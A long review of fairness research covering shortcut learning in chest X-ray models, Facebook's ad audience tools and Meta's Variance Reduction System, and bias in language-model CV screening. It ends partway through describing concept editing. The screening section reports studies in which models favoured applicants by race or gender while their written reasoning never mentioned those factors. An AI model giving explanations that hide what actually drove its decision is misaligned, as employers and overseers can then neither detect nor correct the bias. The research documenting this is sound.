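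A follow-up, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), extended the method to chest X-rays and photographs of faces. The correlations grew as the researchers strengthened the link between attribute and target in the training data, as a measure of shortcuts should. Other detection methods can be much less reliable. *ShortKit-ML* (2026) compares 13 of them, three of which flagged a shortcut every time in test data that contained none.

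### Removing shortcuts at the training hospital

The experiments with artificial bias show what can happen, but not how often it happens with ordinary hospital data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in ordinary data on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of four diagnostic labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts.

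The better a probe could read an attribute, the larger the gap in missed disease between groups tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age on "No Finding", 0.81 for age on enlarged hearts, 0.71 for race on effusion and 0.59 for sex on pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Judging by the published p-values, each correlation rests on roughly 25 to 35 data points rather than thousands of networks, but that is enough to rule out chance. The correlations don't prove that the networks use these attributes, because a training setting that makes a network encode age more strongly could also widen the gap in some other way.

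The comparison of training methods is closer to an experiment. Some methods gave more weight to groups on which the network did badly, while adversarial methods penalised features that reveal the group. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best networks trained with either kind of method closed this gap with a similar AUROC, so developers could remove most of the unfairness at the training hospital with little loss of diagnostic performance.

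The fairer networks were worse in other ways. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the disease. On "No Finding", networks with smaller age gaps in error rates tended to have larger age gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85) and to score lower on two other measures of accuracy.

Removing all information about an attribute from a model's representation can even create a gap between groups in how often the model misses disease. Suppose that 30 of 100 older patients and 10 of 100 younger patients have a disease, and that a model can identify all 40 without flagging anyone healthy. If its representation must contain no information about age, the model has to flag the same share of both groups, say 20%. It then misses at least 10 of the 30 ill older patients, or a third. It can still find all ten ill younger patients, but it also flags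 ten healthy ones.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* proves the general result and proposes hiding the attribute only among patients with the same diagnosis, which is also the idea behind He and colleagues' variant of LEACE. The model could then still flag older people more often. On Dutch census data, in which the researchers had made favourable outcomes rarer in one group, hiding the attribute completely raised the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31, while hiding it only among people with the same outcome lowered the gap to 0.03.

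Their results for chest X-rays were less alarming. When they hid sex from a network that detects fluid in the lungs, the gap in error rates fell from 0.10 to 0.05 with complete hiding and to 0.02 with hiding within each diagnosis. Both methods reduced the AUROC by only 0.01 but made calibration more unequal. Complete hiding probably did no harm here because a probe could still detect sex to some extent, and because disease rates differed less than the rates in the census data. Earlier reports that censoring made models fairer may also have depended on incomplete censoring.

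### Fairness at other hospitals

A developer normally tunes a model on one hospital's data and sells it to others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested their Boston-trained networks on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. For age on effusion, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For race and sex together on pneumothorax, it was −0.50, so the fairest networks in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

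In one of their examples, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and ill women at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2. No test at the first hospital would have revealed this.

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will use the model, so the team tested eight rules for choosing a network using only Boston data. They evaluated the rules on 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. Choosing the network from which a probe could read the attribute least well gave smaller gaps on the outside data, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, an adversarial one did best.

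A possible explanation, which the study does not test, is that some networks are fair where they were trained only because two biases cancel out. A network might rely on age in a way that happens to offset a difference in image quality between wards. That offset could fail at another hospital, and a network with little information about age would be less likely to depend on it. The rule is also an average over the 42 combinations, so following it will sometimes mean choosing the wrong network. The published p-values, some as small as 10⁻⁹⁴, overstate the certainty, since they appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results.

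The US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test clinical AI on data from outside hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators should monitor fairness after deployment, because a model that is fair in its developer's own test may not be fair elsewhere.

### Removing attributes from frozen models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, come to a very different view of the importance of encoding. They used 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR, six foundation models, ten findings such as effusion and pneumonia, and 24 patient attributes, 20 of them illnesses or other conditions from hospital records. Their procedure was:

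1. Run every image through a frozen foundation model and keep the representation.
2. For each number in the representation, fit a linear formula that predicts it from the attribute.
3. Subtract the prediction. For sex, this moves the average representations of men and women together, much as LEACE does.
4. Train a new linear classifier for the finding on what is left.
5. Compare its AUROC with that of a classifier trained on the original representations. The drop measures how much the classifier depended on the attribute.

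| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Drop in AUROC for findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to read and among the least useful. Age came third, with a drop of 0.012, though the study reports a different measure of encoding for it. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patients' records explained 51% of the variation in the drops, and adding encoding strength explained less than one percentage point more. Heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs, so removing information about it also removes evidence of that fluid, while the patient's sex adds little to what the image already shows.

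Kim and colleagues then compared the AUROC for diagnosing Asian, Black, White and other patients. The gap between the best and worst group averaged 0.069 across nine models. In the six models where they tested removal, taking out race narrowed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Taking out heart failure and atrial fibrillation, which are correlated with race, widened it to 0.079. They conclude that encoding, use and subgroup gaps are three separate quantities.

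These findings have several limitations. The removal was only linear, and a small neural network could still recognise sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91 afterwards. When the researchers tried nonlinear removal on five attributes, sex and race again had the least effect, though it was not quite zero. All the foundation models stayed frozen, whereas developers often retrain such models for a particular task. Almost all the results come from one Boston hospital with many seriously ill patients, though a smaller check on CheXpert data gave a similar result for race.

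Because step 4 retrains the classifier, a drop in accuracy near zero shows that the classifier did not need race, but the original may still have used it. The retrained classifier may have reached the same accuracy by other means, as the occupation classifier did after LEACE.

The choice of AUROC matters even more. Suppose that a model has an AUROC of 0.85 within each of two groups, A and B, and that the scores of ill and healthy patients follow normal distributions with the same spread. The model recognises patients in group B and lowers all their scores by 0.2 standard deviations. This doesn't change the AUROC within either group, but with a cutoff that flags 20% of the healthy patients in A, the model detects 73% of ill patients in A and only 66% in B.

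Neither measure that Kim and colleagues used would detect this. The AUROC within group B is still 0.85, because everyone's score moved by the same amount, which kept their order the same. The AUROC over all patients falls by less than 0.001. A model can therefore use group membership in a way that leaves 7% more of one group's illnesses undetected while both measures remain almost unchanged.

Linear removal of race shifts each group's scores by a constant. It could therefore correct this kind of bias, but it could narrow a gap in AUROC only indirectly, through the retrained classifier. Kim and colleagues found larger racial gaps when they used a fixed cutoff, but they measured the effect of removal by AUROC. Averaged over models and findings, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767, a much smaller difference than the gap of 0.069, so the best and worst groups must have varied from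 case to case, partly through chance in the smaller groups.

Askari and Golnari used a cutoff and got a different result. They applied LEACE to remove sex, race and age from the representations of CheXpert images, then trained small neural networks to detect disease. With BiomedCLIP, one of the foundation models Kim and colleagues studied, the underdiagnosis rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for those aged 60 to 80 before removal, and 5.4 points higher after it. AUROC fell by about 0.02. For patients over 80, however, a gap of 2.7 points in their favour became a gap of 3.5 points against them. The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 9.5 points to 4.4, but the results were too uncertain to rule out chance. With a second foundation model, the rate for younger patients improved less and the racial gap hardly changed.

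### How far the findings conflict

There is no real disagreement that diagnostic models use age. Kim and colleagues rank it third among 24 attributes by dependence, and the other X-ray studies also find that it affects errors. Some of that use is legitimate because age changes both the risk of disease and its appearance. It is difficult to determine how much use is too much, and none of the removal methods is enough on its own to do so.

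It is harder to tell whether models use race. The correlation of 0.71 that Yang, Zhang and colleagues found for effusion and the 0.47 that Brown and colleagues found for enlarged hearts both suggest that they do, but Kim and colleagues found almost no dependence. The choice of hospital can't explain the disagreement, since two of the three studies used MIMIC-CXR. Differences in training might explain it, because the networks in the first two studies adjusted all their layers and could build features that link race to disease. The linear classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on a frozen model could only combine the features it received. The first two studies also measured error rates at a cutoff, whereas Kim and colleagues measured AUROC.

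These differences are large enough for all three results to be correct. Networks trained end to end sometimes rely on race for at least some diagnoses, while linear classifiers on frozen models barely need it to rank patients accurately. The first finding does not mean that every network that encodes race is unfair, nor does the second mean that a hospital can ignore encoding. There is less evidence that models use sex, and it comes mainly from pneumothorax diagnosis and the deliberately biased brain scan data.

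The practical advice conflicts more than the evidence does. Kim and colleagues recommend that auditors start with the attributes most closely associated with a finding in the local patient records. Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the model that encodes the least demographic information. The first approach suits a hospital that can check its own records, and the second suits a developer who cannot know where the model will be used.

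A more direct test would remove race from the representations of a fully trained diagnostic network without retraining the final layer, then count missed illnesses at the same cutoff before and after, both at the training hospital and elsewhere. None of these studies took all of these steps.

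## Facebook ad audiences built without protected fields

Outsiders can't probe the inside of Facebook's advertising system the way researchers can probe an X-ray model. But a 2018 lawsuit led Facebook to build a second version of one of its advertising tools without certain demographic fields, which let auditors compare the two versions.

The original tool, Lookalike Audiences, finds people who resemble those an advertiser already knows:

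1. The advertiser uploads a list of people, such as its customers, with details like names, email addresses and phone numbers.
2. Facebook matches these details to user accounts. The matched users form the *source audience*.
3. The advertiser chooses a country and a size, from 1% to 10% of that country's population.
4. Facebook selects that many users who share "common qualities" with the source audience.

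The plaintiffs, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, had sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing ads. In the March 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and credit ads. The changed tool could still use a person's country, region, profession and field of study, but not their age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code or the profile field "interested in". Race is on neither list. Facebook called the new version Special Ad Audiences and said it relied on similarities in people's online behaviour.

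### The audit of both tools

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested how much difference the change made. A later version appeared at a conference in 2022.

The auditors needed source audiences whose make-up they knew, so they used public voter records from New York and North Carolina. For each test, they uploaded a list of 10,000 voters and built one audience with each tool, choosing the smallest size, 1% of the US population.

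The auditors could easily measure gender and age because Facebook tells advertisers the gender and age range of the people who see an ad. They showed the same plain ad for Google Search to audiences built with Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences. When the source list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% through Special Ad Audiences. When the list contained only men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively. The two tools also gave similar results for lists that mixed men and women.

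Age followed the same pattern. A source list of people aged 18 to 24 led to an average age of about 22 with either tool, and a list of people over 65 led to an average between 57 and 63. For the older lists, Special Ad Audiences came slightly closer to the age of a typical Facebook user.

Online behaviour can produce a skew this large even if it predicts gender only moderately well. Suppose that the tool gives every user a similarity score, that men and women are equally numerous, and that the source list contains only women. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and women score 0.82 standard deviations higher on average, the score separates women from men with an AUROC of 0.72. Women would then make up 91% of the top 1% of scores, about the same as in the Special Ad audience. With an AUROC of 0.78, they would make up 96%, the same as in the Lookalike audience.

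The real tool is presumably more complicated, but the calculation suggests how removing fields could reduce a model's information about gender without changing the audience much. It also suggests that the auditors tested the tools where the skew was likely to be greatest, because with the same AUROC of 0.72, women would make up 82% of an audience ten times as large.

### Race and political views

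Facebook does not report the race or politics of the people who see an ad, so the auditors uploaded separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 White voters from North Carolina. They then used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach in a day.

In the auditors' example, an ad could reach 81,000 people on the White list and 397,000 people in the audience they wanted to measure. When they excluded the White list from that audience, its reach fell to 360,000. The audience therefore included 37,000 people from the White list, about 46% of the people on that list whom an ad could reach. The auditors repeated this for the other lists, including lists of registered Democrats and Republicans.

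| Source list | Tool | Share of the same group's large list in the audience | Share of the other group's large list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 42.0% | 16.9% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | Lookalike | 51.6% | 31.8% |
| Democrats | Special Ad | 42.2% | 25.8% |
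| Republicans | Lookalike | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| Republicans | Special Ad | 47.0% | 25.0% |

The evidence doesn't show a clear difference in racial skew between Special Ad Audiences and Lookalike audiences. Sapiezynski and colleagues write that Special Ad Audiences were perhaps slightly less biased by race, but the ratios in their table are higher for Special Ad Audiences. The Lookalike audience built from Black voters contained 3.8 times as large a share of the Black list as of the White list, while the ratio for the Special Ad audience was 5.1. For the audiences built from White voters, the ratios were 2.5 with Lookalike and 3.4 with Special Ad. But when the auditors repeated the test with 20 different source lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller with Special Ad Audiences. The political skew was smaller than the racial one, and its ratios were nearly the same with both tools.

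These results are weaker than those for gender and age because most members of each audience were not on any of the voter lists, so the auditors did not know their race or politics. They call the racial results suggestive rather than conclusive.

### An employer looking for similar people

The auditors also simulated an employer advertising jobs to people like its current staff, using Facebook itself as the employer. They generated every combination of two to five letters, added "@fb.com" and uploaded the resulting 12.4 million email addresses, 11,000 of which belonged to Facebook users. For comparison, they uploaded random US phone numbers until they had another 11,000 matches. They then built a Special Ad audience from each list and showed both audiences the same job-search ad, at the same time and with the same budget.

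In the audience based on Facebook's staff, 88% of the people who saw the ad were men, compared with 54% in the other audience. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of viewers in the first audience and 15% in the second. An employer might have chosen the tool because it left out gender and age.

An ad can reach mostly men or mostly women even when its audience is balanced. The auditors showed several job ads to the Special Ad audience based on random phone numbers, which they expected to be roughly balanced by gender. The people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those who saw one for artificial intelligence jobs were 66% men. This skew arose during ad delivery, the later stage when Facebook decides which members of an audience see which ad.

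### What an outside audit can establish

The audit tested a deployed system using real advertisers' tools and real users. Because the auditors chose the source lists and kept the ad the same, the results show that the make-up of a list affected who saw the ad, even though the audiences were built without the protected fields.

The audit can't show how this happened inside the system. Facebook's model may have learned a representation from which a probe could read gender, or it may have matched people on many separate habits that differ between men and women. The audit also can't show what anyone intended. Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they do not believe Facebook built the tool incorrectly or broke the settlement.

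The result was relevant to a rule that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had proposed in August 2019. The rule would help companies defend a model against discrimination claims by showing that its inputs were not close substitutes for protected characteristics. This defence depends on each input separately, so it could protect a system whose inputs reveal gender only in combination.

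### The 2022 settlement

HUD had also filed a complaint against Facebook in 2018, which led the Justice Department to sue the company, by then renamed Meta, in June 2022. The department described the lawsuit as its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Special Ad Audiences used an algorithm to find users who "look like" others based on protected characteristics. The outside audit could not have proved this claim about the tool's internal workings, and no court ruled on it because the two sides settled on the day the government sued.

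Meta denied wrongdoing in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to stop using both audience tools for housing ads by the end of that year. Meta reports in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) that it also withdrew Special Ad Audiences for job and credit ads because it was concerned that advertisers might use the tool to get around other protections.

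Meta's main new obligation was to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for ad delivery. The system compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it and tries to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the two groups. The 2022 settlement set targets for the outcome, whereas the 2019 settlement had restricted what a tool could use as input.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

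Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction between the ads aimed at that user. Each ad gets a score:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If the model expects men to click on a job ad more often, the ad will win more auctions for men. The VRS intervenes as follows:

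1. It estimates the make-up of the *eligible audience*, everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen an ad on Meta's platforms. People who see more ads count for more.
2. It lets the ad run normally for a first batch of impressions. An impression is one display of the ad to one person.
3. It counts the impressions by sex and estimated race, and adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy.
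4. It compares these shares with those of the eligible audience.
5. In later auctions, it adjusts the bid for particular users to bring the two closer, then measures again after each batch.

The settlement calls the remaining difference "variance", although it is not the usual statistical quantity:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose the eligible audience is 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% White and 10% other, but the impressions are 30%, 20%, 42% and 8%. The differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, 10% of the impressions would have to go to people in other groups.

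The part of the system that adjusts bids receives a representation summarising the user's past behaviour, but never the user's sex or race. Meta trained this part in simulations to find adjustments that reduce variance. Meta acknowledges that the summaries are likely to correlate with demographics, though it adds that many other things influence behaviour. If the summaries were unrelated to race, adjusting bids according to them could not systematically change the racial mix of the audience. The correction therefore depends on information that developers elsewhere try to erase from representations.

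Meta also questions whether the eligible audience is always the right standard. If one group is much less interested in a certain kind of job, showing ads for it equally to everyone may displace ads that some people would have found more useful. But past discrimination may have shaped those interests, as in Meta's example of women who have had few role models in physics.

### Estimating race to correct a disparity

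Meta does not keep the data it needs to measure variance by race. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, reports in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta's user database contains neither self-reported nor inferred race. Meta writes that this lack of data made it hard even to investigate concerns about bias, and that it had to solve this problem before it could build the VRS.

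Its solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and ZIP code using census statistics:

P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

For example, suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all White Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for White, so a resident with this surname has a 67% chance of being Black. Meta assigns people to a group using a threshold of 50%, so it would count everyone with this surname in the neighbourhood as Black, although a third of them are White. In a neighbourhood that is home to the same share of all Black Americans as of all White Americans, it would count everyone with the surname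 as White, although 40% are Black.

Meta uses these estimates only in aggregate, but errors in them can still hide a disparity. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half White, 65% of an ad's impressions go to White people, and BISG classifies 80% of each group correctly. The measured White share of impressions is then 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59%. The true variance is 15%, but the measured variance is 9%, which is within the settlement's 10% limit. Guidehouse found in tests on artificial data that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold, but accepted the threshold because it is standard practice.

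### Compliance results

The settlement's targets specify what share of housing ads must have a variance of no more than 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's fifth report covers May to August 2024:

| Attribute and limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
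| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and the targets had become stricter. In the first report, from 2023, Guidehouse listed a target of 72.2% and a result of 77.2% for ads with over 1,000 impressions under the 10% limit on race.

Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but the firm calculated them from totals that Meta supplied. It tested Meta's method on artificial data but ran no ads of its own, so the match is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

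In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran six ads, including ones for a hair product, golf and university courses. They ran each ad with and without a "housing" label, which switches the VRS on. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, choosing Black voters from some media markets and White voters from others, so that they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location.

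Without the VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average of the ads that ran with the VRS, which could make the system look better than it was. But that estimate, 42% Black, was close to the 43% they calculated from the number of voters Facebook had matched to accounts, so the result is probably sound. Variance by sex was usually below 5% even without the VRS, so the system had little to correct.

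However, ads with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.0%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw less of the ad, including the group that had been at a disadvantage. The researchers generally reached more people in every group than the VRS did when they divided the budget equally between separate campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. This alternative needs a group label for each person, which the researchers had from voter records but Meta would have to infer.

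Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. Variance is calculated from impressions rather than people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give equal weight to every ad above the minimum size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet an 81% target without correcting the largest ads, which receive most of the impressions, though the researchers do not show that it does so.

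### Status in 2025 and 2026

Meta extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). The settlement's targets do not apply to these ads. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% of its impressions went to Black users. The share was 60% to 65% without the VRS and about 43% to 44% with the housing label. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the VRS appears to be much weaker for job and credit ads, where it is voluntary, than for housing ads.

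Public reporting seems to have stopped after the fifth review. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, still listed the report on that review, from October 2024 and revised that December, as the latest. On the earlier schedule, three more would have appeared by then. Meta had promised in December 2023 to post future reports on its own page, but in July 2026 that page had no updates after the promise. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews without anyone publishing them.

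The U.S. Department of Justice announced in January 2023 that court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. After that date, the settlement would no longer require Meta to use the VRS for housing ads, and neither the department's case page nor Meta's page indicates whether Meta would keep it.

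## Language models screening job applicants

Screening software influences whose application a recruiter reads. In 2014, before today's language models existed, Amazon began building programs that rated applicants from one to five stars, based on patterns in CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men. Five people familiar with the project described it to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). They said the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

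Amazon made the software neutral to the terms it had found. But the models used about 50,000 terms from past CVs, and nobody could guarantee that others would not serve as proxies for gender. The software also often recommended unqualified people. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

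An employer can now give CVs to a general-purpose language model without training it on past applications, and can tell it to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the task looks more like real hiring.

### Identical CVs with different names

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real CVs from people in information technology and made copies of each that differed only in the applicant's name, email address and pronouns, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)". They then asked each model whether to interview the applicant.

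The measure was the difference in interview rates. If a model would interview 45% of applicants with typically Black names and 34% of those with typically White names, the gap is 11 percentage points. Both groups have the same CVs, so differences in qualifications can't explain a gap, whereas differences in illness could explain one in the X-ray studies.

Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned it not to favour or penalise historically disadvantaged groups. A third asked it to check for hidden assumptions, and the last set out principles of fair hiring at length.

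The simple test gave the models little information about the employer. A more realistic version added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's public careers page. The table shows the racial gap in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the models favoured Black applicants.

| Model | Simple test | With Meta's details |
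|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |

Karvonen and Marks report the gap for Mistral in their abstract as "up to 12%". With single instructions, some gaps reached 15 points. Every clear gap produced by the added details favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were mostly smaller, at 6.8 points for Mistral and 6.1 for GPT-4o.

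Karvonen and Marks write that anti-bias instructions reduced bias to nearly zero in the simple test. Their tables only partly support this, because every run included an instruction, so there is no run without one for comparison. They rely on earlier studies for evidence that instructions make a difference. GPT-4o also favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple test.

Stricter selection appears to explain only part of the increase in Mistral's gap. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test but only 40% with Meta's details, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. Suppose that a model scores every CV, that the scores follow a normal distribution, and that it accepts everyone above a cutoff. Mistral's gap of 1.9 points in the simple test then corresponds to a bonus of 0.09 standard deviations for Black applicants. With the stricter cutoff,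 the same bonus would produce a gap of about 3.4 points. The actual gap was 11.6 points, so under these assumptions the added text must also have made race matter more to the decision.

It is not clear what in the text had this effect. The three commercial models still favoured Black applicants and women by similar amounts when Karvonen and Marks deleted the part of Meta's careers page that praises a broad range of perspectives, which a model might treat as a request for diversity. The same happened when the text described Palantir and the job was in Texas.

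The format of the answer mattered too. When the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, the gaps shrank. They describe this as no measurable bias, although GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants and women by 3.8 points each. They then added an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the racial gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points in the three commercial models. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet here, because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.)

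When few applicants are accepted, even a modest percentage-point gap can mean very unequal chances. Given one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 6.3% of White applicants and 12.6% of Black applicants with the same CVs.

### Colleges and hobbies instead of names

Many employers remove names before they screen applications. To test whether this is enough, Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

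All four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points. A college can also suggest prestige or a field of study, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race. The researchers found better evidence by editing the models' internals. When they neutralised a direction derived from explicit signs of race in other texts, most of the gap disappeared.

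In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested many more cues of this kind in Singapore. They used a language model to write 100 CVs, then made 40 nameless versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular ethnicity and gender. Eighteen models then compared or scored the CVs.

The models could also infer the applicants' attributes when asked. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. The list of languages was enough to infer ethnicity, but inferring gender took several weaker cues together. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.474 for gender with languages only, 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering added next and 0.980 with hobbies as well.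 Human volunteers did about as well as the models, so a recruiter could notice these cues, unlike the signs of race in an X-ray.

The models most often ranked Chinese men highest. CVs with Chinese or Caucasian cues generally did better than those with Malay or Indian cues. Karvonen and Marks found a different pattern, in which models favoured the historically disadvantaged group.

Some cues may be relevant to a job, as membership of a robotics club might be for an engineering role. But in a further test with four models, the CVs differed only in the language listed, and no job required a particular language. The models still chose the version associated with Chinese applicants most often. Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotyped cues, so little can be inferred about ordinary CVs from the size of the gaps.

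### Reasoning that leaves out race and gender

An employer may not be able to catch discrimination by reading a model's explanations of its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined the written reasoning of three commercial models in tests where the decisions showed a significant race or gender gap. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender.

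Claude 4 Sonnet was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In a selective test, it accepted Black applicants and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the name and pronouns on 63 CVs reversed the model's decision, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

In one of these cases, the model recommended Tamika Williams for an interview and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV. Its explanation for Williams was that about 20 years of experience outweighed a military background and a poorly formatted CV, while its explanation for Baker was the outdated format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who read only one of them.

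*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such omissions. One language model suggests attributes that might affect a decision and, for each attribute, writes two versions of each application, one with it and one without. The method flags an attribute if it changes decisions significantly but the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips.

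Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on the same collection of CVs that Karvonen and Marks used. Five models favoured women without mentioning gender, and five favoured people with typically Black names without mentioning race. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points. This confirms the earlier finding with a different method and more models, but it is not a fully independent replication because both studies used the same CVs.

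The seventh model in the study, Grok 4.1 Fast, behaved differently. Its reasoning on unaltered applications mentioned one race-related attribute 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But mentioning an attribute doesn't prove that the model used it. In loan decisions, Grok's reasoning sometimes included an applicant's background but described it as irrelevant.

Asking models to explain their decisions does not reliably make those decisions fairer. In Tan and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, asking for explanations raised the average gap between the best and worst groups from 6.5 to 7.2 points. The gap shrank for some models and grew for others, with no statistically significant overall trend.

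### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks then tried to change how the models process race and gender internally. They used *affine concept editing*, which works on a model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each piece of the text. For each layer, the procedure for race is:

1. Run the model on short artificial texts, such as hiring and credit decisions, that describe either a Black or a White person. Average the activations for each group.
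2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then rescale the whole list to length 1. This gives a direction *u* that tracks race.
3. Calculate where each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint *b* as the neutral value.
4. When the model reads a real CV, replace every activation *v* with *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*. This sets its position along *u* to *b* and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged.

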